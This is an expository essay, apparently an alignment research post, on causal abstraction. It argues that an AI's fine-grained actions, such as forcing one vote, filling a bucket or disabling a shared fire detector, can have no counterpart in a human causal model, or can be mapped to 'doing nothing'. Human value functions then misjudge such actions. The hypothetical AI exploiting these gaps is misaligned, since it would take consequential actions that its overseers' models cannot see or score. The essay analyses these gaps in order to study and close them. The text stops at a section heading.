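# AI actions that a human causal model cannot represent

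## Human and AI causal models, and two ways to carry values between them

A causal model describes how some quantities determine others, and what would happen if someone set one of them directly. People reason with coarse causal models, such as that a switch turns on a lamp or a medicine lowers a fever. An artificial intelligence (AI) may model the same situations in far finer detail, with variables that no person has thought of. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) cite work showing that AI systems acting in the physical world rely on accurate world models, which have learned causal structure at a suitable level of detail.

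Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Researchers have applied it to gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the motions of about 10²² molecules per litre, to the El Niño climate pattern, and to neural networks they want to explain in readable terms. The field is about ten years old and has several closely related definitions of abstraction. Lorenz and Tull note that there is no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

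The problem of unrepresentable AI actions arises when the detailed, low-level model belongs to an AI and the coarse, high-level model belongs to a human. Human values attach to states of the high-level model, since those are the states a person can conceive of. To act on these values, the AI has to connect its own options to them, but some of those options may have no description in human terms.

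### Causal models and interventions

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, divide the model's variables into endogenous variables, which the model explains, and exogenous variables, which are background factors it takes as given. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. An assignment of values to all the exogenous variables is called a context. If no variable depends on itself in a loop, one can solve the equations for a given context in order, causes before effects. The solution gives one value for every endogenous variable and is called a state.

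A person's model of a desk lamp needs two endogenous variables, the switch (up or down) and the lamp (lit or dark). The context is whether a hand has pushed the switch up. One equation sets the switch according to the hand, and the other sets the lamp according to the switch.

An intervention sets chosen variables to fixed values from outside. Formally, it replaces their equations with constants and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, "lamp ← dark" might represent unscrewing the bulb. It replaces the lamp's equation but not the switch's, so the new model allows the switch to be up while the lamp is dark. Intervening differs from observing in what it lets a person infer. A person who merely sees a dark lamp can infer that the switch is down, but a person who has unscrewed the bulb can infer nothing about the switch from the dark lamp. Interventions formally represent actions,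 and the empty intervention, which sets no variables, represents doing nothing. Some authors also allow interventions that replace one equation with another, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses "hard" only for those that assign constants. The human lamp model has nine hard interventions, because each of its two variables can be left free or set to either of two values.

Now suppose the AI also has a model of the wiring. This model has four endogenous variables: the switch position, the wiring (straight, cut or reversed), the current (flowing or not) and the filament (glowing or cold). The wiring is straight unless someone changes it. With straight wiring, current flows when the switch is up; with cut wiring, it never flows; and with reversed wiring, it flows when the switch is down. The filament glows when current flows. The model has 108 interventions.

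### Translating between the two models

A state map, written τ, sends each low-level state to a high-level state. For the lamp, τ copies the position of the switch and marks the lamp as lit when the filament glows. The wiring and the current are left-out variables, which τ ignores. In larger models, a cluster of low-level variables usually determines one high-level variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), for example, still groups low-level variables this way and puts those that correspond to nothing at the high level in a separate cell.

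An intervention map, written ω, sends low-level interventions to high-level ones. Raising the switch in the AI's model corresponds to raising it in the human's. Cutting the wire, stopping the current and cooling the filament all correspond to "lamp ← dark", so ω can be many-to-one. An action is mapped to nothing if ω sends it to the empty intervention. Fixing the wiring at straight, where it already was, is an example.

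The two maps have to fit together, and the requirement that they do is the commutation condition. There are two routes from a low-level action to a high-level state. One can carry out the action in the low-level model and translate the resulting state with τ. Alternatively one can translate the action with ω and carry out its counterpart in the high-level model. The condition holds if both routes always end in the same place. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, write it context by context. With M_L and M_H for the two models, c for a low-level context and c′ for the high-level context that matches it, the condition on an intervention i is

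τ( M_L(c, i) ) = M_H( c′, ω(i) ).

Cutting the wire passes the test. In the AI's model, the filament goes cold and the switch stays where the hand put it. τ translates this into a state where the lamp is dark and the switch follows the hand. The human model gives the same state when the lamp is set to dark ("lamp ← dark").

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example in which a high-level causal model fails to match a more detailed one. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their diet experiments contradicted each other. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same high-level counterpart, "raise total cholesterol", but opposite effects on the heart, so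 no single high-level prediction can be right for both. Dalcy's Alignment Forum post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* draws the general lesson that a high-level variable is good if its effects are the same no matter how its value is changed.

Reversing the lamp's wires is a different kind of failure. The switch still follows the hand, but the lamp now does the opposite of the switch, and none of the nine human interventions has that effect. Fixing the lamp makes it lit or dark whatever the hand does, fixing the switch takes it out of the hand's control, and doing nothing leaves lamp and switch in agreement. Rubenstein and colleagues state that, in general, if an action leaves every high-level variable free to vary, no non-empty high-level intervention can represent it, because such an intervention always holds at least one variable constant. That leaves only the empty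 intervention, which wrongly predicts that lamp and switch will agree. So ω has to stay undefined for it, which makes the reversal an unmapped action. Lorenz and Tull's framework allows for this by letting the map from low-level to high-level interventions be partial.

The lamp's intervention map, ω, was chosen by hand to satisfy the commutation condition. Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion, τ-abstraction, computes ω from τ alone, and under it cutting the wires and reversing them would both count as doing nothing.

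### Why the definition comes with a list of allowed interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first general definition of a faithful translation between causal models, the exact transformation. In each model, a distribution over contexts yields a distribution over states for each intervention. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every intervention on a stated list, intervening in the low-level model and then translating the resulting states gives the same distribution as translating the intervention and applying it in the high-level model. The interventions on the list are called allowed, or admissible in some later papers. The map ω, which translates the interventions, must also be surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise a person could reason about interventions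 that nobody can carry out.

Finally, ω must preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another without undoing it, its counterpart must extend the other's counterpart in the same way. Suppose the AI cuts the lamp's wire and then heats the filament with a battery. At the low level, the second step adds to the first. But the counterpart of cutting is "lamp ← dark", and the counterpart of both steps together is "lamp ← lit", which contradicts "lamp ← dark" instead of extending it. Cutting alone and cutting plus heating each satisfy the commutation condition, but an exact transformation can have at most one of them on its list.

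Earlier treatments of causal models had assumed that one can intervene on any variable in any way. Rubenstein and colleagues instead list the allowed interventions, partly because they want an intervention in a model to correspond to something that people can physically do. They describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains. The only available actions are to remove one bulb, the other, or both. With three two-valued variables (each bulb, and whether the room is light), the model has 27 conceivable interventions, but the list contains only four of them, including the empty intervention, which changes nothing.

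The other part is mathematical. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several familiar simplifications are exact, and remark that they would not be with larger sets of interventions. One of their theorems permits a modeller to drop variables on which no allowed intervention acts. A person can therefore use a model of a lamp that omits the wiring, as long as everyone leaves the wiring alone. Another theorem replaces many small variables with their average. It allows interventions that set all the variables in a group at once but none that sets a single member, because the average could then still vary with the rest. Beckers and colleagues explain more generally that where τ combines variables, some low-level interventions amount to only part of an intervention on a high-level variable, and restricting the allowed interventions removes them. They see a similar need for restrictions at the high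 level, since it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

Restricting the list of allowed interventions can make an abstraction trivial. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated causal models, give each a single possible context and allow only the empty intervention. Each model then qualifies as an exact transformation of the other. The claim that a human model faithfully abstracts an AI's model is therefore only as strong as the list behind it. Beckers and Halpern describe the list as the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other". This freedom does no harm for a scientist, who also chooses the experiments, but an AI chooses its actions from whatever its own model makes available. If it can rewire the lamp, leaving the rewiring off the list keeps the theorem true but does not stop the AI from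 doing it.

### Carrying a utility function across

Let U be a human utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the high-level model, with higher numbers for better states. We can use U to score an intervention i in the AI's model in two ways.

Value transfer through actions translates the action first. It gives i the expected utility of its human counterpart, with the human model supplying the consequences:

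value through actions = E[ U( M_H(c′, ω(i)) ) ],

where E is the average over contexts, weighted by their probabilities. If ω(i) is undefined, so is this expression.

Value transfer through outcomes lets the AI's model work out the consequences and translates only the result:

value through outcomes = E[ U( τ( M_L(c, i) ) ) ].

The intervention map does not appear in this expression. The value exists whenever τ is defined on the states that i can produce.

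Suppose a person at the desk wants light, so U is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. The probability that a hand has pushed the switch up is 0.9.

| Action in the AI's model | Result if the hand has pushed up | Result if it has not | Human counterpart | Value through actions | Value through outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | up, lit | down, dark | empty intervention | 0.9 | 0.9 |
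| Raise the switch | up, lit | up, lit | switch ← up | 1 | 1 |
| Cut the wire | up, dark | down, dark | lamp ← dark | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the wires | up, dark | down, lit | none | undefined | 0.1 |

The two values agree in the first three rows because the commutation condition holds there, so both routes give the same high-level state, to which U assigns a single number. The methods can differ only on actions for which the condition fails or ω is undefined. An action with no counterpart among human actions can still have a human value. Reversing the wires is such an action, and its human value is 0.1 because it leaves the switch and lamp in positions that the person already knows how to rank.

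Published work on decision-making has mostly carried values between models through actions. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) study an agent that repeatedly picks an action and collects a reward, with a detailed (low-level) and a coarse (high-level) causal model of the same choice. They prove that the average reward of a low-level action differs from that of its high-level counterpart by at most e + s, where e is the largest gap between the reward distributions at the ends of the two routes and s is the largest distortion introduced by translating the reward. When rewards at both levels come from a single U on high-level states, s is zero, and the bound limits how much value carried through actions can differ from value carried through outcomes. The bound does not cover unmapped actions, because Zennaro and colleagues assume that every relevant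 low-level intervention has a counterpart.

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, turn this into an algorithm that comes close to value transfer through actions. In their test problem, an agent tries to limit infections in an epidemic by choosing one region to lock down. A coarse simulator, which needs less compute, groups the regions into larger communities and runs in longer time steps. The algorithm first tries every coarse lockdown, discards those that score well below the best, and then searches the detailed simulator using only the fine-grained lockdowns whose coarse counterparts remain. With 20 coarse trials and 100 fine ones, it lost less reward than a standard search of all the regions, as long as the cut-off was strict enough. The method depends on ω being defined for every lockdown, because the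 search would never try one without a coarse counterpart, however good it was.

An advantage of going through actions is that the prediction comes from the human model, so a person can follow it and dispute it. Going through outcomes uses the AI's model for the prediction, so the person has to trust both that model and the translation of its results. It also misses whatever τ leaves out. If the AI strips the insulation off the wire and the lamp still works, τ maps the result to a raised switch and a lit lamp, and the action scores as well as any other that leaves the lamp lit. The human model does not include the danger of electric shock, so U cannot count it.

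We also can't assume that τ is defined everywhere. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022), a review of the field, observes that all the existing definitions require τ to cover every low-level state, however unlikely. Part of the reason is mathematical, since a distribution over low-level states carries over to the high level only if each of those states maps to a high-level state. Zennaro explains that dropping the requirement would involve choosing a set of relevant outcomes and rescaling the probabilities over what is left. Full coverage is easy for a desk lamp, but it is much less obvious that τ can cover every state when an AI's actions lead to states that people have no concepts for. This problem is related to what the alignment literature calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals refer to things that its new picture of the world no longer contains.

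Proposals to "ignore" actions without a counterpart are ambiguous for the same reason. Ignoring may mean forbidding them. This loses nothing in the lamp example, since raising the switch lights the lamp whatever the hand does, but it would be wasteful wherever an unmapped action was the best one available. Ignoring may also mean scoring the actions as if they did nothing, which gives the reversal a score of 0.9 when its value through outcomes is 0.1. It may mean giving them a default score of zero, but whether that is cautious depends on the scale. If the same preferences are written as 0 for a lit lamp and −1 for a dark one, zero ties with the best action available. Or it may mean only leaving the actions off the list on which the abstraction has to hold, which doesn't determine what the AI will do about them.

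The lamp is an easy example because its one unmapped action ends in familiar states. We have to settle case by case whether the actions that a human model cannot represent generally end in states that human values can still rank. In each case, we also have to settle whether a rule that ignores those actions keeps an AI away from its most dangerous options or just leaves them unjudged.

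## Changing one vote: an action the definitions leave undefined

Elections offer a familiar example of an unmapped action. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters decide on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each vote (1 for, 0 against) and one for the total votes in favour. The context determines which advertisements run and how each voter would respond to every combination of them.

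A political scientist might prefer a coarser, high-level model that sorts the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters or young singles, and records only how many in each group vote in favour. It keeps the two advertisements and replaces the overall total with a two-valued variable for whether the proposition won. The state map τ adds up the votes within each group and checks whether the overall total is a majority.

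The coarse model is a faithful summary if the only interventions are on the advertisements. Running an advertisement is the same action at both levels, and both models give the same group totals and winner. Beckers and Halpern point out that this depends on leaving individual votes alone, because it is unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to making voter 3 vote in favour. An AI that models every voter has 198 actions of this kind, two for each vote.

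### Computing the intervention map from the state map

Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose the intervention map ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern show how this freedom can hide a difference between two models. In the first model X determines Y, and in the second X and Y are unrelated. Suppose the first allows only interventions that set X, and the second allows only interventions that set X and Y to the same value. Both kinds of intervention end with X equal to Y. If ω pairs them, the commutation condition holds in both directions, and each model counts as an abstraction of the other. But τ leaves every state unchanged here, so ω should leave every intervention unchanged too.

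Their remedy, Definition 3.12, computes the intervention map from τ alone. To find the counterpart of a low-level intervention that sets some variables X to values x, one first collects all low-level states in which X = x. The other variables take every combination of values, including combinations that the model's equations would never produce. One then translates each of these states with τ, and finally looks for a high-level intervention Y ← y such that

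τ( all low-level states with X = x ) = all high-level states with Y = y.

If such a high-level intervention exists, it is ω_τ(X ← x). There can't be two, because the set on the right determines which high-level variables are constant and their values. If none exists, ω_τ is undefined for X ← x, and the action is unmapped.

Suppose someone sets all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 in favour. Every state that fits this action has a first-group total of 20, while the other high-level variables can still take any values, so the action's high-level counterpart is "first total ← 20". Setting the official count to 60 has the counterpart "the proposition wins", even if all 99 people voted against it, because the definition also includes states in which the count and the votes disagree.

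Suppose someone sets only voter 3's vote, to 1. The first group's total can then be anything from 1 to 33. A hard intervention on the total can only fix it or leave it free, and neither matches this action. Fixing the total doesn't match because the total still varies, and the empty intervention doesn't match because it would allow a total of 0.

*Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth's review of the paper, explains the equation as a match in both directions. Every state compatible with the low-level action must translate into a state compatible with the high-level action, and every state compatible with the high-level action must be the translation of some state compatible with the low-level one. For voter 3, "first total ← 20" fails the first condition because a total of 5 is also possible. The empty intervention fails the second because it allows a total of 0, which is impossible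 when voter 3 votes in favour.

This calculation uses only τ and the values that each variable can take, not the equations of the two models. Whether an action has a counterpart therefore does not depend on how much the action changes. Because the equations are not used, ω_τ also maps cutting the desk lamp's wire to doing nothing. τ does not depend on the wiring, so every high-level state is still compatible with a cut wire.

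### How many actions have a counterpart

With three voters, an intervention can leave each vote free, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 3³ = 27 interventions.

| Votes set | Number of interventions | Totals still possible | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | all four | empty intervention |
| one | 6 | three of four | none |
| two | 12 | two of four | none |
| all three | 8 | one | total ← that number |

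Nine of the 27 interventions have a counterpart. In a group of n voters, with n at least 2, only the 2ⁿ interventions that set every vote and the empty intervention, which sets none, have one. They make up (2ⁿ + 1)/3ⁿ of all interventions on the group, or about 1.5 in a million for a group of 33. An intervention on all three groups has a counterpart only if it sets all or none of the votes in each group, so the share falls to about 4 in 10¹⁸.

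These fractions show that the mapped actions are a tiny and rather arbitrary selection, although they count every combination of settings equally and an AI would not pick its actions at random. Suppose each of the 99 voters is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, so that the proposition passes with probability 0.5. Forcing a single vote in favour raises this to about 0.54. Forcing either 32 or all 33 of the votes in one group raises it above 0.9999, but only the action on all 33 has a counterpart. Value transfer through actions would therefore assign a value to forcing all the votes in a group, but not to forcing all but one of them or to forcing a single vote.

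Forbidding unmapped actions would rule out persuading one person, but taking over an entire group would still be judged on its merits. Scoring unmapped actions as if they did nothing would give the 32 forced votes the same value as an election the AI left alone.

### What the definitions require of unmapped actions

Beckers and Halpern build three notions of abstraction on ω_τ, each stricter than the one before. None of them directly constrains how unmapped actions behave.

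A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level model if it meets three conditions. First, τ must be surjective, so that every high-level state is the translation of some low-level state. Second, there must be a surjective map from low-level contexts c to high-level contexts c′ under which the commutation condition holds for every allowed intervention in every context. In the election, this map uses the 99 voters' dispositions to compute each group's total under each combination of advertisements. Third, the allowed high-level interventions must be exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones.

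The third condition excludes unmapped actions from the list because they have no counterparts. A modeller may also leave out mapped actions. For example, the election with only the advertisements on the list is a τ-abstraction, even though ω_τ is also defined for actions that set whole groups.

In a strong τ-abstraction, the modeller no longer chooses which low-level interventions to list. The list must contain every intervention for which ω_τ is defined, so it leaves out only those that ω_τ doesn't map. The high-level counterparts of the listed interventions must include every intervention on the high-level model. Any action a person can describe in the human model therefore corresponds to one that can be done at the low level, and the human model correctly predicts its result.

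A strong τ-abstraction is constructive if each high-level variable depends only on its own cluster of low-level variables and no two clusters overlap. Some low-level variables may still belong to no cluster. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and say that the election example easily becomes constructive when interventions are added. They conjecture that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive under minor technical conditions. Wentworth and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) propose counterexamples.

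Later definitions mostly leave out partial actions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, the intervention map covers only interventions on complete clusters. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) compares constructive τ-abstraction with α-abstraction, which assigns each relevant low-level variable to a high-level one and then translates the values. The consistency test for α-abstraction involves only interventions on the full set of low-level variables behind a high-level variable. The paper proves the two definitions equivalent, provided that every low-level state arises in some context.

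Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is more naturally a translation downward, from high-level questions to low-level ones. For example, "What happens if someone sets the first group's total?" becomes "What happens if someone sets all 33 votes?" Translating downward doesn't require a meaning for a single vote, so it suits a scientist who starts from a human question and wants to know how to test it on a detailed system. An AI choosing among its own actions has to translate upward, and most of those actions are partial.

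### When high-level variables overlap

When groups are separate, each vote counts toward only one total. Beckers and Halpern also consider a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels, where the two high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The upper-left quarter belongs to both halves, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500.

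Here even an action that sets every pixel behind a high-level variable can be unmapped. Fixing the upper count requires setting all 5,000 pixels in the upper half, including the 2,500 in the upper-left quarter. The left count then depends only on the lower-left quarter, so it can take only 2,501 of its 5,001 values. Like the total of a group in which one vote has been set, it is neither fixed nor free to take every value. For the same reason, no low-level action corresponds to the human intervention "set the upper count to 3,000". Setting every pixel in both halves does correspond to a human intervention, one that fixes both counts. The two counts therefore form a τ-abstraction but not a strong one. Replacing them with a single count of the black pixels in the two halves together makes the abstraction strong.

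When there is an overlap, an action can also impose a relation between high-level variables. Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples has three two-valued low-level variables and two high-level ones. Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. Setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 makes Y₁ and Y₂ both equal to X₃, so each can still be 0 or 1 but they can no longer differ. No human intervention of the form "set Y₁ to this value" has that effect, so the action is unmapped. Beckers and Halpern list it as the only unmapped action in the example. By their definition, however, setting X₁ alone to 0 is also unmapped, because it rules out only the combination Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = 0. Setting X₂ alone to 0 is unmapped too, because it rules out only Y₁ = 0, Y₂ = 1.

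### What an unmapped action does in a single context

ω_τ has to give one answer for all contexts at once. In any one context, forcing voter 3's vote leads to one definite group total, and the human model can represent that total perfectly well. In a constructive abstraction this observation extends to every unmapped action. Beckers and Halpern do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions and a basic property of causal models.

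The property is called composition. *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) states that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway has no effect on the other variables. If a lamp is going to be lit anyway, forcing it to be lit changes nothing else. The original state already satisfies every remaining equation, and it also satisfies the new one, which sets the variable to the value it has in that state. The original state therefore solves the modified model, and if the modified model has only one solution, it is that state.

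Galles and Pearl prove composition for all causal models whose equations have a unique solution under every intervention. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, includes it among his axioms for models without feedback loops and for models with loops but unique solutions. Without a unique solution, there may be no single value that a variable "would have had". For example, if the only equations are X = Y and Y = X, both variables could be 0 or both could be 1. For models without loops, *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* shows that only two properties are needed to characterise what interventions would do. These are composition and effectiveness, which means that a variable forced to a value takes that value.

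Galles and Pearl's version adds one forced variable at a time, but one can apply it repeatedly because each step leaves the rest of the state unchanged. *CausalProfiler* (2025), which generates test problems for causal machine learning, checks its randomly generated models with a version for whole sets of variables.

Take a constructive abstraction, a context c, and a low-level action i that sets only some of the variables in a cluster Z. Let Y be the high-level variable that corresponds to Z.

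1. Carry out i in context c. In the resulting state M_L(c, i), every variable in Z has some value. Call the full list of these values z.
2. Let i* be the action that does everything i does and also sets the rest of Z to the values in z. By composition, M_L(c, i*) = M_L(c, i).
3. Since i* sets the whole cluster, ω_τ is defined for it. Its counterpart is Y ← y, where y is the value that τ computes from z.
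4. A constructive abstraction is strong, so the commutation condition holds for every mapped action, including i*. Therefore

τ( M_L(c, i) ) = M_H( c′, Y ← y ).

In context c, the unmapped action has the same high-level result as the human intervention Y ← y. If i sets variables in several clusters, the same steps apply to all of them together, and the counterpart sets one high-level variable for each cluster. The argument also covers actions that also set left-out variables, because τ ignores those variables and ω_τ remains defined for i*.

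Suppose a committee of three passes a motion if at least two members vote for it. The high-level model keeps the total number of votes for the motion and the result. The action forces the third member's vote to 1, and its counterpart in the high-level model changes with the context.

| How the members would vote | Total and result if left alone | Total and result with the third vote forced | Human intervention with the same result |
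|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, fails | 1, fails | total ← 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, fails | 2, passes | total ← 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1, fails | 1, fails | total ← 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2, passes | 3, passes | total ← 3 |

Forcing the vote to 1 makes the total 1 if the votes start at (0, 0, 0) and 2 if they start at (1, 0, 0). No single intervention on the total produces both results, so the action has no counterpart, even though each row has one when considered separately.

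Part of this result is trivial. Whenever τ is surjective, a person can describe any high-level state as the outcome of setting every high-level variable to its value in that state. Every action therefore matches some human intervention in every context, even if the human model gets no causal relations right. The four steps establish more, because the matching intervention sets only the variables whose clusters the action touches. In the second row of the table, the person sets only the total, to 2, and it follows from the human model that the motion passes.

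### Predicting and valuing an unmapped action

The match holds for each low-level context, but a person using the high-level model may not know which context applies. In both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the committee's total would be 1 without interference. Forcing the third vote to 1 raises the total to 2 in the first context and leaves it unchanged in the second. The two contexts are identical in the human model, so even a rule such as "if the total would have been 1, make it 2" does not describe the action.

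Probabilities can define this action at the human level. If the three members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, a total of 1 is equally likely to come from any of them. Given that the total would have been 1, forcing the third vote to 1 makes the total 2 with probability 2/3 and leaves it at 1 with probability 1/3. At the human level, this is like setting the total at random, with probabilities that depend on what it would have been. Soft interventions, which replace an equation instead of fixing a value, can express this dependence.

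The lottery gives the action a human value. Let the utility be 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. With the third vote forced, the motion passes unless both other members vote against it, so the value through outcomes is 3/4. Doing nothing has value 1/2, "total ← 1" has value 0, and "total ← 2" has value 1. The value through actions is undefined, as it was for reversing the lamp's wires.

In an exact constructive abstraction, an unmapped action has the same human-level outcome in each context as some human intervention on the same high-level variables. Its human value in that context therefore lies between those of the worst and best such interventions. Averaged over contexts, though, an unmapped action can be worse than every fixed human intervention, because the intervention it matches can change with the context and be a bad one for each.

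The guarantee also covers only what τ records. Group totals don't show whether a voter changed their mind after an argument or a threat. This is true whether someone forces one vote in a group or all 33.

### Where the argument breaks down

Step 4 requires the completed action i* to be an allowed intervention. In a plain τ-abstraction the modeller can exclude it, and then the conclusion can be false. Suppose a person believes that the committee's mood decides both the total and the result, and that the total does not affect the result. The mood is a number from 0 to 3, the total equals the mood, and the motion passes if the mood is at least 2. If the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, this model is a τ-abstraction of the real committee, because it predicts the total and the result correctly in every context.

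The AI forces the third vote to 1 in context (1, 0, 0), so the total becomes 2 and the motion passes. In the human model the mood is 1, so the model wrongly predicts that the motion fails, whatever the total is set to. Setting the total is not on the list, so the commutation condition does not check whether the model gets it right. The election example has the same gap when only the advertisements are on the list.

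Small differences in how the definitions are worded matter here. Schooltink and Zennaro's restatement of constructive τ-abstraction requires the high-level list to be complete, but not the low-level list. Read literally, it could approve only one way of producing each group total, and the votes in i* might not be among the approved ones. The definition that covers all interventions on complete clusters is enough for actions that stay inside clusters, but not for actions that also change left-out variables. The argument also assumes that τ covers every state, which the definition in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* does not require.

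Exactness is also a demanding requirement. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) identifies an assumption behind most existing definitions, the abstract invariance condition. This condition rules out variables like total cholesterol, which merge low-level values with different downstream effects. The committee satisfies it because the votes affect the result only through their total. If the third member were a chair with a veto, the votes (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) would have the same total but different results, so "total ← 2" would no longer have a definite effect.

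Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with three insurance plans. Two are cheap, but claims succeed 90 percent of the time under one and only 10 percent under the other. An analyst who merges them into "cheap plan" cannot say what assigning someone a cheap plan would do. Xia and Bareinboim therefore treat the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones, where the randomness represents the information lost in the abstraction. Customers with cheap plans are split evenly between the two, so the analyst can predict that half of claims under cheap plans will succeed. But if an AI deliberately chose the worse plan, the analyst would still predict a 50 percent success rate when the actual rate was 10 percent. Once invariance fails, the human model can mispredict an action even if the action has a counterpart in the model.

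It is uncertain how often exact abstractions occur. Wentworth's favourite example of causal abstraction was a fluid model that summarises the motion of many particles. He later found that this model isn't a τ-abstraction, and concluded that the definition applies to considerably fewer cases than he had first thought. The committee result is best read as describing the ideal case. It shows that an action can lack a counterpart in the human model even when that model makes no mistakes.

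The choice of clusters also determines which actions are unmapped. Schooltink and Zennaro describe a model in which smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits in the lungs, and the tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. Suppose nobody can measure the tar. If every variable has to belong to a cluster, a modeller might group tar with smoking. Quitting smoking then sets only part of a cluster, so an ordinary human action becomes unmapped. They prefer to leave tar out of all the clusters, which restores separate interventions on smoking and pollution. But a treatment that cleared the tar would then act only on a left-out variable, so ω_τ would map it to nothing even if it prevented cancer.

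## Changing a mass: an action the map records as doing nothing

When someone forces a single vote, the intervention map ω_τ at least returns no answer. But it maps some other actions that lack a true counterpart to the empty intervention, even though those actions have large effects. Beckers and Halpern give an example from elementary physics.

Their low-level model describes an object near the earth's surface by its velocity v, height h and mass m, none of which affects the others. The high-level model has only the object's kinetic energy K and potential energy P. The state map is

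τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh).

Suppose the object is a bucket hanging from a crane, and an AI fills it until its mass is 10 kg, without changing its velocity or height. To find the human counterpart of "mass ← 10", we translate every low-level state in which the mass is 10. Velocity and height can still take any values in these states, so any pair of energies K and P is possible, with v = √(2K/10) and h = P/98.1. Every pair is also possible when nobody intervenes, so ω_τ maps the action to doing nothing. The same holds for any other positive mass.

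If the bucket starts at 1 kg, moving at 1 metre per second and 1 metre above the ground, filling it multiplies both energies by ten. The table compares this, in joules, with other actions on the same bucket.

| Action | Human counterpart | Predicted K and P | Actual K and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | empty intervention | 0.5 and 9.81 | 0.5 and 9.81 |
| mass ← 10 | empty intervention | 0.5 and 9.81 | 5 and 98.1 |
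| velocity ← 0 | K ← 0 | 0 and 9.81 | 0 and 9.81 |
| velocity ← 2 | none | undefined | 2 and 9.81 |
| velocity ← 2, mass ← 10 | K ← 20 | 20 and 9.81 | 20 and 98.1 |

Any human model of K and P makes only one prediction for the empty intervention in a given context, so it cannot get both of the first two rows right. In the last row, the action corresponds to a non-empty intervention, but the prediction is right only for kinetic energy.

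The mistake comes from comparing sets of possible states. Multiplying every positive number by ten changes each number but gives the same set, the positive numbers. Similarly, filling the bucket changes its energies in almost every context but leaves the set of possible energies the same.

A modeller choosing the map by hand could avoid this by leaving the action unmapped, as with the reversed lamp wires. Beckers and Halpern derived ω_τ from τ to prevent modellers from hiding differences between models, but the derived map can omit an action's effects.

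### A wrong value instead of a missing one

Suppose a person wants the bucket to do little damage if it falls, and assigns utility 1 to states with at most 50 joules of potential energy and 0 to the rest. Doing nothing has value 1. Value transfer through actions also gives "mass ← 10" a value of 1, because this method scores the action's counterpart, the empty intervention. Value transfer through outcomes gives the action a value of 0, because the full bucket has 98.1 joules.

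Mapping an action to doing nothing is worse than leaving it unmapped, because the AI gets no sign of a problem. An AI might forbid unmapped actions, ask a person about them or give them a low default score, but none of these rules applies to an action mapped to doing nothing. In the bucket example, a ban on unmapped actions would stop the AI from raising the velocity to 2, which leaves the potential energy unchanged, but would let it fill the bucket. If the AI instead scores unmapped actions as if they did nothing, leaving an action unmapped is no better, since the AI makes the same mistake in both cases.

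The error can also hide good actions. If the bucket started at 10 kg, emptying it to 1 kg would make it safe, but this would score 0, the same as leaving it full. Value transfer through actions gives every mass setting the same score, so the choice between them would depend only on other considerations, such as speed or cost.

### Disabling a shared fire detector

The same failure occurs with two-valued variables. Beckers and Halpern give an example with three low-level variables and two high-level ones, in which X₃ contributes to both Y₁ and Y₂. This could describe a building with two sirens. Each siren sounds if its own detector (X₁ or X₂) or a shared detector (X₃) triggers. The human model records only which sirens sound.

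Suppose an AI disables the shared detector by setting X₃ to 0. Each siren can still sound or stay silent, depending on its own detector, so all four combinations remain possible and ω_τ maps the action to nothing. Beckers and Halpern calculate how much the action changes the probability that both sirens stay silent. If the three detectors independently fail to trigger with probabilities a, b and c, that probability is abc. Disabling the shared detector changes it to ab.

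Suppose the shared detector triggers in a fire with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The probability that both sirens stay silent is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and disabling the shared detector raises it to 0.81. If a person assigns utility 1 to at least one siren sounding, value transfer through actions gives disabling the detector a value of 0.919, while its value through outcomes is 0.19. But forcing the shared detector on has the correct counterpart, "both sirens sound".

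### Removing the action from the list

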